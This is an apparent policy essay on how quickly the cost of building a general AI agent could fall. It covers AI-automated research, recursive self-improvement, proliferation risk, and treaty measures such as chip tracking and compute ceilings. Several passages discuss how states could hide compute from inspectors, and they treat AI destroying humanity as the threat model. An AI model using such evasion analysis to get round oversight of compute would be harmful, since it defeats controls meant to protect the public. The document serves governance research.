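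Some services fall in between. Drexler lists ways to confine a system from outside, such as limiting the information it receives, training it on a focused set of tasks, or distilling a large model into a smaller one. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, the smallest student kept most of its teacher's score in mathematics but scored less than half as well as its teacher in graduate-level science. A specialist like that gives an outsider little help in building a general agent. But distillation requires a general teacher, so a regime that relies on it has to guard the teacher's weights for as long as it wants new specialists.

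### Services that do AI research

AI research is central among the services Drexler describes. In his Future of Humanity Institute report, people gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results, and AI technology improves without any single system that improves itself. Drexler sees no obvious limit to how far this could raise progress per hour of human effort. He argues that basic research needs little human intervention because its results don't act on the world directly. If he is right, the services would raise software efficiency for everyone who learns the new methods, including people who want to build a general agent.

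By 2026, AI systems were very good at some bounded research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude receives code for training a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. The test is close to Drexler's idea of a service because the goal and the measure of success are fixed, and Claude only rewrites, runs and times the code.

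Real research is much less tidy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

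Anthropic's own models produced these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-made work and the lack of a standard method. A constant error could not easily produce a jump from 1 to 26 percent, but a newer model that rates such work more generously could explain some of it.

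The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had already run into this limit, because its staff could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

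### Whether research has sped up twofold

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which was less definite. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold.

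Newer evidence has made the public statement out of date. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

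The twofold figure depends on how METR analyzes the test scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may overstate progress on messier work. The years before the speed-up may also have been unusually slow. However, METR found no sign of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had no confidence in that conclusion.

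Staff estimates are much higher and much less reliable. Employees told METR in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Colleagues at METR disagreed.

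Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, says public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk handing other developers a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern supports the critics' case, because it assumes that one company's research methods could speed up others. Secrecy can slow the spread of these methods, but open-weight developers have still stayed within about three to seven months of the leaders.

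We can roughly estimate how fast software efficiency might now be growing by assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of the product of training compute and software efficiency. We also assume that compute used to grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If capability now grows 1.9 times as fast while compute grows as before, efficiency must be growing about 34-fold a year, or about ninefold with the lower figure of 1.4. The 34-fold estimate is probably too high, because the scores favour tasks that are easy to check and this method counts every improvement in training data as efficiency. Both estimates also describe one leading company, and an outsider would benefit later and to a lesser extent.

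### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

In response to METR's finding, thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate on its own. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, calls an acceleration self-sustaining only if it continues while the number of researchers, the training compute and the other outside inputs stay fixed. Anthropic's research accelerated while its computing budget was growing quickly.

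Their test multiplies three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

return to research × research gained per capability point × capability points gained from better methods > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham's team assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They estimate from the records of past models that each 2.7-fold gain in effective compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number, which is how much each extra point of capability raises research productivity, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

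The team estimates the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop had about 60 percent of the strength it needed. The team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

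The result is sensitive to the rate of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would pass the test. It would fail again if the staff's real gain was only twofold, or about 4 percent a point. Research effort may also be more than tripling each year, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in mid-2026, but the margin is too small for a strategy to rely on.

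A loop that passes the test may still stall. If a training run has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 45 percent, and making that part free would save only another 5 percent of the original total. Some parts also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham's team expects AI to help most where results are easy to check. They think a burst of progress in coding, mathematics and software tuning is more likely in the near term than equal progress at everything, and such a burst might bring no progress on the missing parts of a general agent. But they add that a narrow system that searches for better scores might discover a general way to learn from far fewer examples.

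### What a regime would lose by excluding these services

To judge whether a service shortens the window, a regulator could ask whether its weights would help someone build a general agent and whether its output speeds up AI development. The answer to both is usually no for models that predict protein structures, forecast the weather or read medical scans, if their developers trained them only for that task. These services hardly affect the window, apart from an occasional invention and the money they earn for chip makers. The biology-only AI that Yudkowsky might exempt from his proposed halt would belong in this group.

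A service that is narrow by construction can still make a general agent cheaper to build. A system that only designs chips or speeds up training code would be useless as the core of an agent, but its work makes training runs cheaper, including those of outsiders. A general model that drafts letters produces harmless output, but its weights would be valuable to someone building an agent. AI research services of the kind Anthropic measured contribute in both ways, because they also run on general models.

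If a regime excluded general models, its members would lose today's coding agents and most office assistants, and with them much of the reason businesses pay for AI. They would also lose the service that develops new services, which makes Drexler's collection comprehensive. Human engineers would have to build each new service, so members would have fewer of them and get them later. Some defensive work would suffer too, since general models are now among the best tools for finding software flaws.

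A ban on AI research services would also end some help with safety. Mint reports that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and about 12 percent of the part that AI itself directed. Losing that help matters if people are meant to use the delay to learn how to build general agents safely, although on these figures the ban would stop about seven times as much other AI research. A regime could exempt safety research, but the researchers would need a general model, and somebody would have to keep its weights secure for decades.

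Aguirre's looser proposal avoids most of these losses, but it allows general-purpose systems, which would save an outsider the most work.

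## How long the window lasts at the measured rates

Suppose a general agent would cost $1 billion today, roughly the price of Grok 4's final training run. A builder with $1 million has to wait until the cost falls. If s is the yearly gain in software efficiency and h the yearly gain in hardware performance per dollar, then:

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (s × h)^t

The builder can start once this cost equals the budget. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the wait in years:

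t = ln(starting cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(s × h)

Epoch AI's figure for h is 1.49. If s is 10, the cost falls 14.9-fold a year. A fall from $1 billion to $1 million is a factor of 1,000, so it takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln 14.9, or about 2.6 years. The table gives the time for other software factors and for higher starting costs.

| Software factor per year | Basis | Yearly fall in cost | $1 billion to $1 million | $10 billion to $1 million | $100 billion to $1 million |
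|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Contest to train small models | 2.4× | 8.0 years | 10.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 2.23 | Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 3.3× | 5.8 years | 7.7 years | 9.6 years |
| 3 | Models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 4.5× | 4.6 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | Ho's judgement | 15× | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 20 | Scher's own guess | 30× | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 3.4 years |
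| 60 | Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 89× | 1.5 years | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |

The waits differ much less than the rates do, because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. Ho's 80 percent interval for the software factor runs from 2 to 50, a 25-fold spread, but the corresponding waits are 6.3 and 1.6 years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a range that reaches a 400-fold yearly reduction, using a method it describes as quite unreliable, and even that rate shortens the wait only to 1.1 years.

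All of these figures extrapolate from a world without a narrow-services regime. Researchers measured the rates while companies were buying more chips every year, publishing some of their methods and releasing models for others to copy. The faster rates are also for matching a capability that somebody had already reached. A regime would change these conditions, so the table is a baseline rather than a forecast of what would happen under one.

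The hardware factor is uncertain too, since chip rents rose for much of 2026. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the cost would take 3.0 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million with a software factor of 10, 6.3 years with a factor of 3 and 14.7 years with a factor of 1.6. If hardware kept getting cheaper but methods stopped improving, it would take about 17 years.

### A higher starting cost, or a floor

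The starting cost of $1 billion is probably too low, since a whole project of Grok 4's size might cost $10 billion. Each tenfold increase in the starting cost lengthens the window by 0.9 years with a software factor of 10, 1.5 years with a factor of 3, and 2.7 years with a factor of 1.6. With a factor of 10, a starting cost that is a hundred times too low makes the estimated window only 1.7 years too short.

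The formula also assumes that the cost can keep falling forever, but some expenses don't shrink when chips and methods improve. Five engineers who earn $200,000 each would use up a million-dollar budget in a year without renting a single chip. If F is the part of the cost that never falls, the wait becomes:

t = ln((starting cost − F) ÷ (budget − F)) ÷ ln(s × h)

For a builder with $1 million and a software factor of 10, a floor of $500,000 lengthens the wait from 2.6 to 2.8 years, and a floor of $900,000 lengthens it to 3.4. With a floor of $1 million or more, that builder can never afford the agent. These floors would hardly change the wait for a builder with $20 million.

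The length of the window for small builders may depend more on how far better methods can reduce the compute requirement than on how fast they do so. Suppose methods can cut it from 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 50, but no further. At a tenfold yearly rate, developers would reach that limit in 1.7 years. After that, only cheaper hardware would lower the cost, which would fall to $1 million after 7.5 years instead of 2.6. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, the rough figure for a human lifetime of learning, would make no difference because the cost would reach $1 million first.

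Scale dependence could also impose such a limit. In the simple model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, capability can't exceed the square of training compute. In the model's arbitrary units, a capability of 10,000 would need at least 100 units of compute, however good the algorithm. The paper doesn't claim that real progress is this dependent on scale, but even a milder version could keep small builders out.

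### Testing the formula on GPT-2

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 for Karpathy's nanochat in January 2026, which offers a check on the formula. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, while nanochat needed about three hours on eight H100s.

With hardware improving 1.49-fold a year, the formula predicts that this 589-fold fall would take 2.4 years at a software factor of 10, 4.3 years at 3, and 7.3 years at 1.6. The fall took about seven years, which is closest to the slowest row of the table. That implies a software factor of about 1.7, far below most of the published estimates.

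Part of the explanation is that the cost did not fall steadily. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covered an earlier attempt by Karpathy in 2024, on eight H100s that together cost $28 an hour. The cost fell 64-fold in the first five years, or about 2.3-fold a year. It then fell another ninefold in about a year and a half, or roughly fourfold a year. The comparison between the two periods is only rough because the 2024 and 2026 models did not have to pass the same tests.

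Cheaper hardware accounts for most of the fall in cost between 2019 and 2024, when computing became about ten times cheaper by Gundlach's estimate. Nearly all of the fall between 2024 and 2026 came from software, which cut the training time from 24 hours to three, while the rent for eight H100s only dropped from $28 to $24 an hour. By early March 2026, nanochat contributors had cut the time further, to just over two hours, mostly by switching to a different collection of training text.

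The change of pace probably reflects effort as much as invention. Few people had a reason to build a cheaper GPT-2 in 2021, when much better models already existed. Later, public contests led people to try it as a hobby, and the record began to fall every few weeks. A capability's recorded cost falls only when someone tries to lower it, so the seven-year average probably understates how fast a determined builder could have lowered it. More people would presumably try to build a cheap general agent than a cheap GPT-2.

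GPT-2 is also a poor test of the gains that account for most of the higher estimates. The most important improvements since 2012 help large training runs much more than small ones, and nanochat's run used only about 24 chip-hours. A model at GPT-2's level also gains little from training in reasoning. The higher estimates include distilled models as well, and Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT took only 3 percent of the compute used to train its teacher model.

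But a high rate measured over a year or two is hard to believe over a much longer period. Ho illustrates this by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain part of the gain but isn't sure they can account for one that large. The shorter windows in the table are less affected, because a tenfold rate has to last only 2.6 years to cut the cost from $1 billion to $1 million.

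### A newer test at the level of GPT-4

Scher's data allow a similar check on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 was the first model on his trend lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. On those lines, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year for 5 points, 70-fold for 10, 11-fold for 15 and 8.6-fold for 20. The 20-point line is the fairest because it is closest to GPT-4's actual score. GPT-4 scored higher than the other lines required, so some of the apparent reduction on them comes from later developers aiming lower.

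The 20-point line runs through eight models over 28 months. At 8.6-fold a year, the compute needed would have fallen about 150-fold over that period, from the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch estimates for GPT-4 to about 1.4 × 10^23. At late-2026 rents of $2.74 per H100-hour, better software alone would have cut the cost from $40 million to about $270,000. With hardware also improving 1.49-fold a year, the cost would fall almost 13-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for GPT-2.

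This estimate is much closer to the higher ones, partly because it uses the same kind of evidence, including test scores that later developers may have tuned their models to reach.

A general agent would resemble GPT-4 more than GPT-2, since it would probably need a large training run and extensive post-training, but its first builder would have no finished agent to copy. A software factor between 3 and 10 therefore seems a reasonable baseline. That gives a window of 2.6 to 4.6 years for the cost to fall from $1 billion to $1 million, or 3.4 to 6.2 years if the whole project costs $10 billion today.

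### Who could pay, and when

Builders with more than $1 million could afford the project sooner. The next table shows when, using illustrative budgets and a starting project cost of $10 billion.

| Builder | Budget | Software factor 1.6 | Software factor 3 | Software factor 10 | Software factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich states and the largest companies | $10 billion | Now | Now | Now | Now |
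| Other large firms and many smaller states | $1 billion | 2.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| Well-funded start-ups | $100 million | 5.3 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Small groups | $1 million | 10.6 years | 6.2 years | 3.4 years | 2.7 years |

The builders in the top row can already pay, so falling costs matter only once the regime has persuaded each of them not to build or prevented them from building. At all but the fastest of these rates, it then has about one to three years before it has to deal with a much larger group.

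The public record shows, though, that a group that can afford to build a model can still be far from building one. The prices below cover only the final training run, at $2.74 per H100-hour.

| Training compute | Price in late 2026 | First known model | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $190,000 | AlphaGo Master, 2017 | At least 324 models by May 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | GPT-4, March 2023 | 33 models from 12 developers by mid-2025 |
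| 10^26 FLOP | $190 million | Grok 3, February 2025 | About 30 models projected by the start of 2027 |

Epoch AI found that the first two models above 10^23 FLOP, both from DeepMind, played Go, and that the next one did not appear until 2020. The number of large language models above this level grew quickly after 2021. Models above 10^25 FLOP spread faster. By release date, three developers had passed that mark by the end of 2023, about eleven by the end of 2024 and twelve by mid-2025. They came from the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. A regime could have covered the 10^25 level through one company in early 2023, but two years later it would have needed four governments to cooperate.

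Still, twelve developers are a tiny fraction of the organisations that could afford $19 million. Epoch AI identified 22 models that it could not rule out, and any public list would miss secret models, but these don't explain the whole difference. Some organisations lack the chips or experienced staff, and many others have no reason to train such a model because they can download one or rent one by the hour. The count is therefore good evidence of how many developers chose to build such a model, but weaker evidence of how many could have.

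The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is likely to keep rising. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP, the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

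These are counts of models, and one company may release several a year, so the number of developers will be much lower. But the counts understate how widely ability spreads, because a training run of a given size produces a better model each year.

The group near the frontier grows far more slowly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also forecasts how many models each year will use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, and the median forecast stays at 14 to 16. A general agent would at first be within reach of that small group. Once somebody has shown how much compute it takes, that amount becomes a fixed level like the ones in the table, and the number of builders past it grows every year.

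Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these two tendencies the access effect and the performance effect. Cheaper computing lets more actors reach a given level of performance, but it also raises the level the largest investors can reach. The leaders therefore tend to discover dangerous abilities first, and governments can use the interval to prepare defences before those abilities spread. A narrow-services regime gives up that early warning for general agents. If its members keep to the rules, the first general agent will come from an outsider, who may not disclose it.

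### Five others within two years

Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. GPT-4 doesn't have that capability, but it was clearly ahead of its rivals at release, so it offers a rough test of how long such a lead lasts.

Nobody matched GPT-4 for almost a year. Then Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four models released in the previous four weeks that scored near or above it, one each from Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Inflection. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude 3 overtook GPT-4 for the first time on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

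Yudkowsky's guess was too slow if we count from GPT-4's release. Four rivals caught up in one year, and within two years about ten other developers had trained models above 10^25 FLOP, though not all of those models were as good as GPT-4. But his guess was about when the leader has an ability, not when the public sees it, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Counting from then, he was nearly right, because Meta and xAI had joined the first four by August 2024, making six rivals in two years.

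Cheaper training explains little of this delay. The first rivals were rich or well-funded companies, and they spent much of the year assembling chips and learning to use them. GPT-4 probably needed around 20,000 of Nvidia's A100s, and a company without that many chips or experience with such large runs could not match the model immediately at any price. This suggests adding about a year to the waits in the tables, at least for builders near the frontier. A small group arriving later could rent the few hundred chips it needed and would have less to learn if others had published the method.

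OpenAI was also selling access to GPT-4 throughout that year, which showed rivals what was possible and gave them answers to study. A general agent built in secret might take others longer to match.

### What many builders do to the risk

If each of N independent builders has a 2 percent yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives a yearly risk of about 10 percent for five builders. The risk is 22 percent for twelve builders, the number of developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. It rises to 64 percent for fifty, and with 500 a catastrophe is almost certain.

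Over several years, the exponent becomes the total number of builder-years, so five builders over ten years are as dangerous as fifty over one. Suppose the number of builders starts at one and triples each year, roughly as the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP did over its first 27 months. The first four years then contain 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 builder-years, and the total risk is 55 percent. If a regime kept the first builder from starting for one year, those four years would contain 13 builder-years, and the risk would be 23 percent. Even a short delay can therefore substantially lower the risk over a fixed period, although the total still reaches 55 percent a year later unless people have used the time to lower p.

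Nobody has measured p, and 2 percent is only an example. If p were 0.1 percent, 500 builders would still produce a yearly risk of 39 percent.

The assumption that builders are independent is doubtful, because most would probably use the same published methods and start from the same few open-weight models. Suppose the common method has a 90 percent chance of being safe and a 10 percent chance of being badly flawed, in which case each builder has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the year. The average p is still 2 percent, but fifty builders now produce a risk of 10 percent instead of 64, because none of them causes a catastrophe if the method is safe. Five builders already produce a risk of 7 percent, so most of the danger comes from the first few, and limiting the number of later ones achieves much less.

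The assumption that p is constant is also doubtful. It could fall over time if safe methods spread, or if an early accident scares everyone into being more careful. It could also rise, since later builders would have less money to spend on testing. Rules that most developers obey would raise it further, because the cautious developers would stay out and leave the builders who worry least about the danger. A p estimated from today's leading companies would probably be too low for those builders.

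## How far limits on chips, training and research could slow the fall in cost

The rates at which the cost of a general agent falls were measured while developers competed freely. A narrow-services regime that ended much of that competition should slow the fall. How much would depend on what the rules cover and on how far the technology and knowledge had spread before they took effect.

### Why the measured rates need not hold

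A follower learns less from a leader who has stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and the follower has less to learn, until its progress comes only from its own research. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader. It takes 12 months to catch up with a leader who halts. It then advances at about an eighth of the speed the leader would have reached with the same capability on the same date.

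Gan chose the six- and twelve-month figures to match another group's guesses, so they describe a scenario. The mechanism is more credible than the figures, and it matters most in the final steps toward a general agent, when an outsider would have nobody to copy.

A limit on the size of training runs would also limit the scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a long restriction could redirect research towards methods that suit small runs. These are the methods that an outsider with few chips most needs.

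New methods require experiments, and a regime could restrict the chips available for them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined the effect of such limits by cataloguing 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adding up the compute that each original paper reported. Researchers could still have developed about half of them under either a limit of eight H100s or a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can now perform in 28 hours.

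If the half of the innovations that researchers lost was worth as much as the half they kept, progress would halve on a logarithmic scale. A software factor of 3 a year would become 1.7, and a factor of 10 would become 3.2. This is only an illustration, because Barnett didn't weight the innovations by their usefulness. His totals also leave out failed experiments, which may have used a lot of compute, but researchers with a small compute budget would waste less of it. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

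That conclusion may become less true. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP. It isn't clear whether good ideas now take more compute to find or researchers have simply used the chips they had. A tight limit on compute would stop many innovations only in the first case.

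### What a regime cannot take back

People will still have the published methods and the open-weight models they downloaded before the regime began, so an outsider can start from where public work stood at that point. Existing chips also keep working for years.

A government can sign an agreement and still run a secret project with researchers it already employs, without publishing the results. The project would lose the help of the field's foreign leaders, but it could keep everything its own people discovered. Signatories would also continue legal research on narrow services, some of which would apply to general AI. Neither would restore the pace of an open race, but together they make it unlikely that software progress would stop.

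### Tracking the chips

The most detailed plan for slowing the fall in cost comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It is also meant to stop progress before anyone builds a human-level system that could automate AI research. It would permit narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and the continued use of existing general models.

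Under the chip rules, signatories would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. The two leading governments could also limit how many chips factories produce each year.

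Inspection is feasible because few companies make the essential parts. Besides ASML and TSMC, inspectors would mainly have to watch the two or three companies that make most of the special memory AI chips need. China's emerging supply chain is an exception, but in this plan China is one of the inspecting governments.

Existing chips are harder to control than new ones. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes a similar agreement called Plan A. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

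Even that would leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. For every ten million H100-equivalents in the world, 150,000 (1.5 percent) would be missing, enough to complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 100 days. The missing chips would probably be scattered, which would make them much harder to use for one run, but nobody knows how well a determined state could gather them. The AI Futures Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

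A secret data centre also needs electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the consumption of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a state could conceivably power such a site without using the grid. Chips' performance per watt has been improving about 1.6-fold a year. After five years at that rate, a site with the same computing power would need only 12 megawatts, and inspectors would have to distinguish it from hundreds of ordinary data centres. This is one reason the MIRI draft bans research on more efficient AI chips.

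The MIRI draft allows chip production to continue because people want to run existing AI services, but this could let a country that cheats catch up faster. In Gan's model, computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries refrain from advancing. A follower that cheats needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The draft's annual production limit could slow this decline.

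Accumulated chips would also make the end of a regime more dangerous. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains, a laboratory that resumes work after a pause has more compute than when it stopped, so it passes the next milestones faster. If chips' performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year for ten years, the hardware cost of a general agent would be 54 times lower when the regime ended, even if nobody improved the methods.

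### A ceiling that has to fall

A *compute ceiling* is a legal upper limit on the training compute of any one model. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal combined a falling ceiling with tracking of all the AI chips that companies sell. Another early version, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had a "Moratorium Threshold" that no state could cross and a separate "Danger Threshold" that triggered regulation. The MIRI draft gives exact numbers:

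| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, on-site approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe applications |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

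These limits are low by the standards of late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the compute the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling there because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, and it leaves some room for methods to improve.

That room might not last long. Suppose training a general agent would take 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, as much as Grok 4 took. Methods would have to improve 500-fold before someone could build one under the ceiling. This would take 5.7 years at threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, or 2.1 years at 20-fold a year, Scher's later guess in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The agreement's technical body could lower the ceiling as methods improved, but the ceiling would eventually be low enough for ordinary hardware to reach.

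An H100 that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second gets through about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The time until a ceiling falls to that level is:

years = ln(starting ceiling ÷ 1.3 × 10^22) ÷ ln(yearly reduction)

| Yearly reduction in the ceiling | Starting at 10^25 FLOP | Starting at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 25 years | 17 years |
| 2× | 10 years | 6 years |
| 3× | 6 years | 4 years |
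| 10× | 3 years | 2 years |

After that, the owner of a single chip could break the law by running it for a year. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the ceiling kept falling threefold a year, one or two years later it would match what a home computer can do in a year. Inspectors can't search every home, and Scher and colleagues consider it morally undesirable to monitor consumer computers at all. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) aims to exempt them, unless dangerous AI comes to need very little compute.

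The limit on cluster size would become hard to maintain sooner. If it also had to shrink threefold a year, it would fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could already reach the draft's limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in about six months at 40 percent utilisation, or in two and a half months on MIRI's more optimistic assumptions. Someone with a downloaded general model could therefore exceed that limit without owning any hardware that inspectors would look for.

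Setting the first ceiling far below the dangerous level would delay these problems. A ceiling at one hundredth of the compute needed to train a general agent could stay unchanged for about four years if that requirement fell threefold a year, or two years if it fell tenfold. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so regulators could not be sure how much time they had.

A falling ceiling on training compute would eventually affect narrow services too. A ceiling that started at 10^25 FLOP would forbid a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's after 7.4 years if it fell threefold a year, or after 3.5 years if it fell tenfold a year. Methods for predicting protein structures might improve as fast as methods for general models, but this isn't guaranteed, and a better successor to AlphaFold 2 might need more compute.

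The MIRI draft deals with this by letting its technical body authorise larger training runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other applications that the body considers safe. Inspectors could check the training data, which would clear a service built to be narrow but not a general model restricted to one use. Low limits on training runs, with these exceptions, would push developers towards the services that least help an outsider build unsafe general AI.

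Aguirre would enforce his caps partly through security features built into the chips. That could reduce the need for inspectors, but chips already in use lack these features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to withstand interference by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They hope that, within another one or two years, owners could retrofit the chips inspectors were already tracking. If progress were tenfold a year, a ceiling that started at 10^25 operations might by then have fallen to what a single chip could perform.

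### Limits on research and publication

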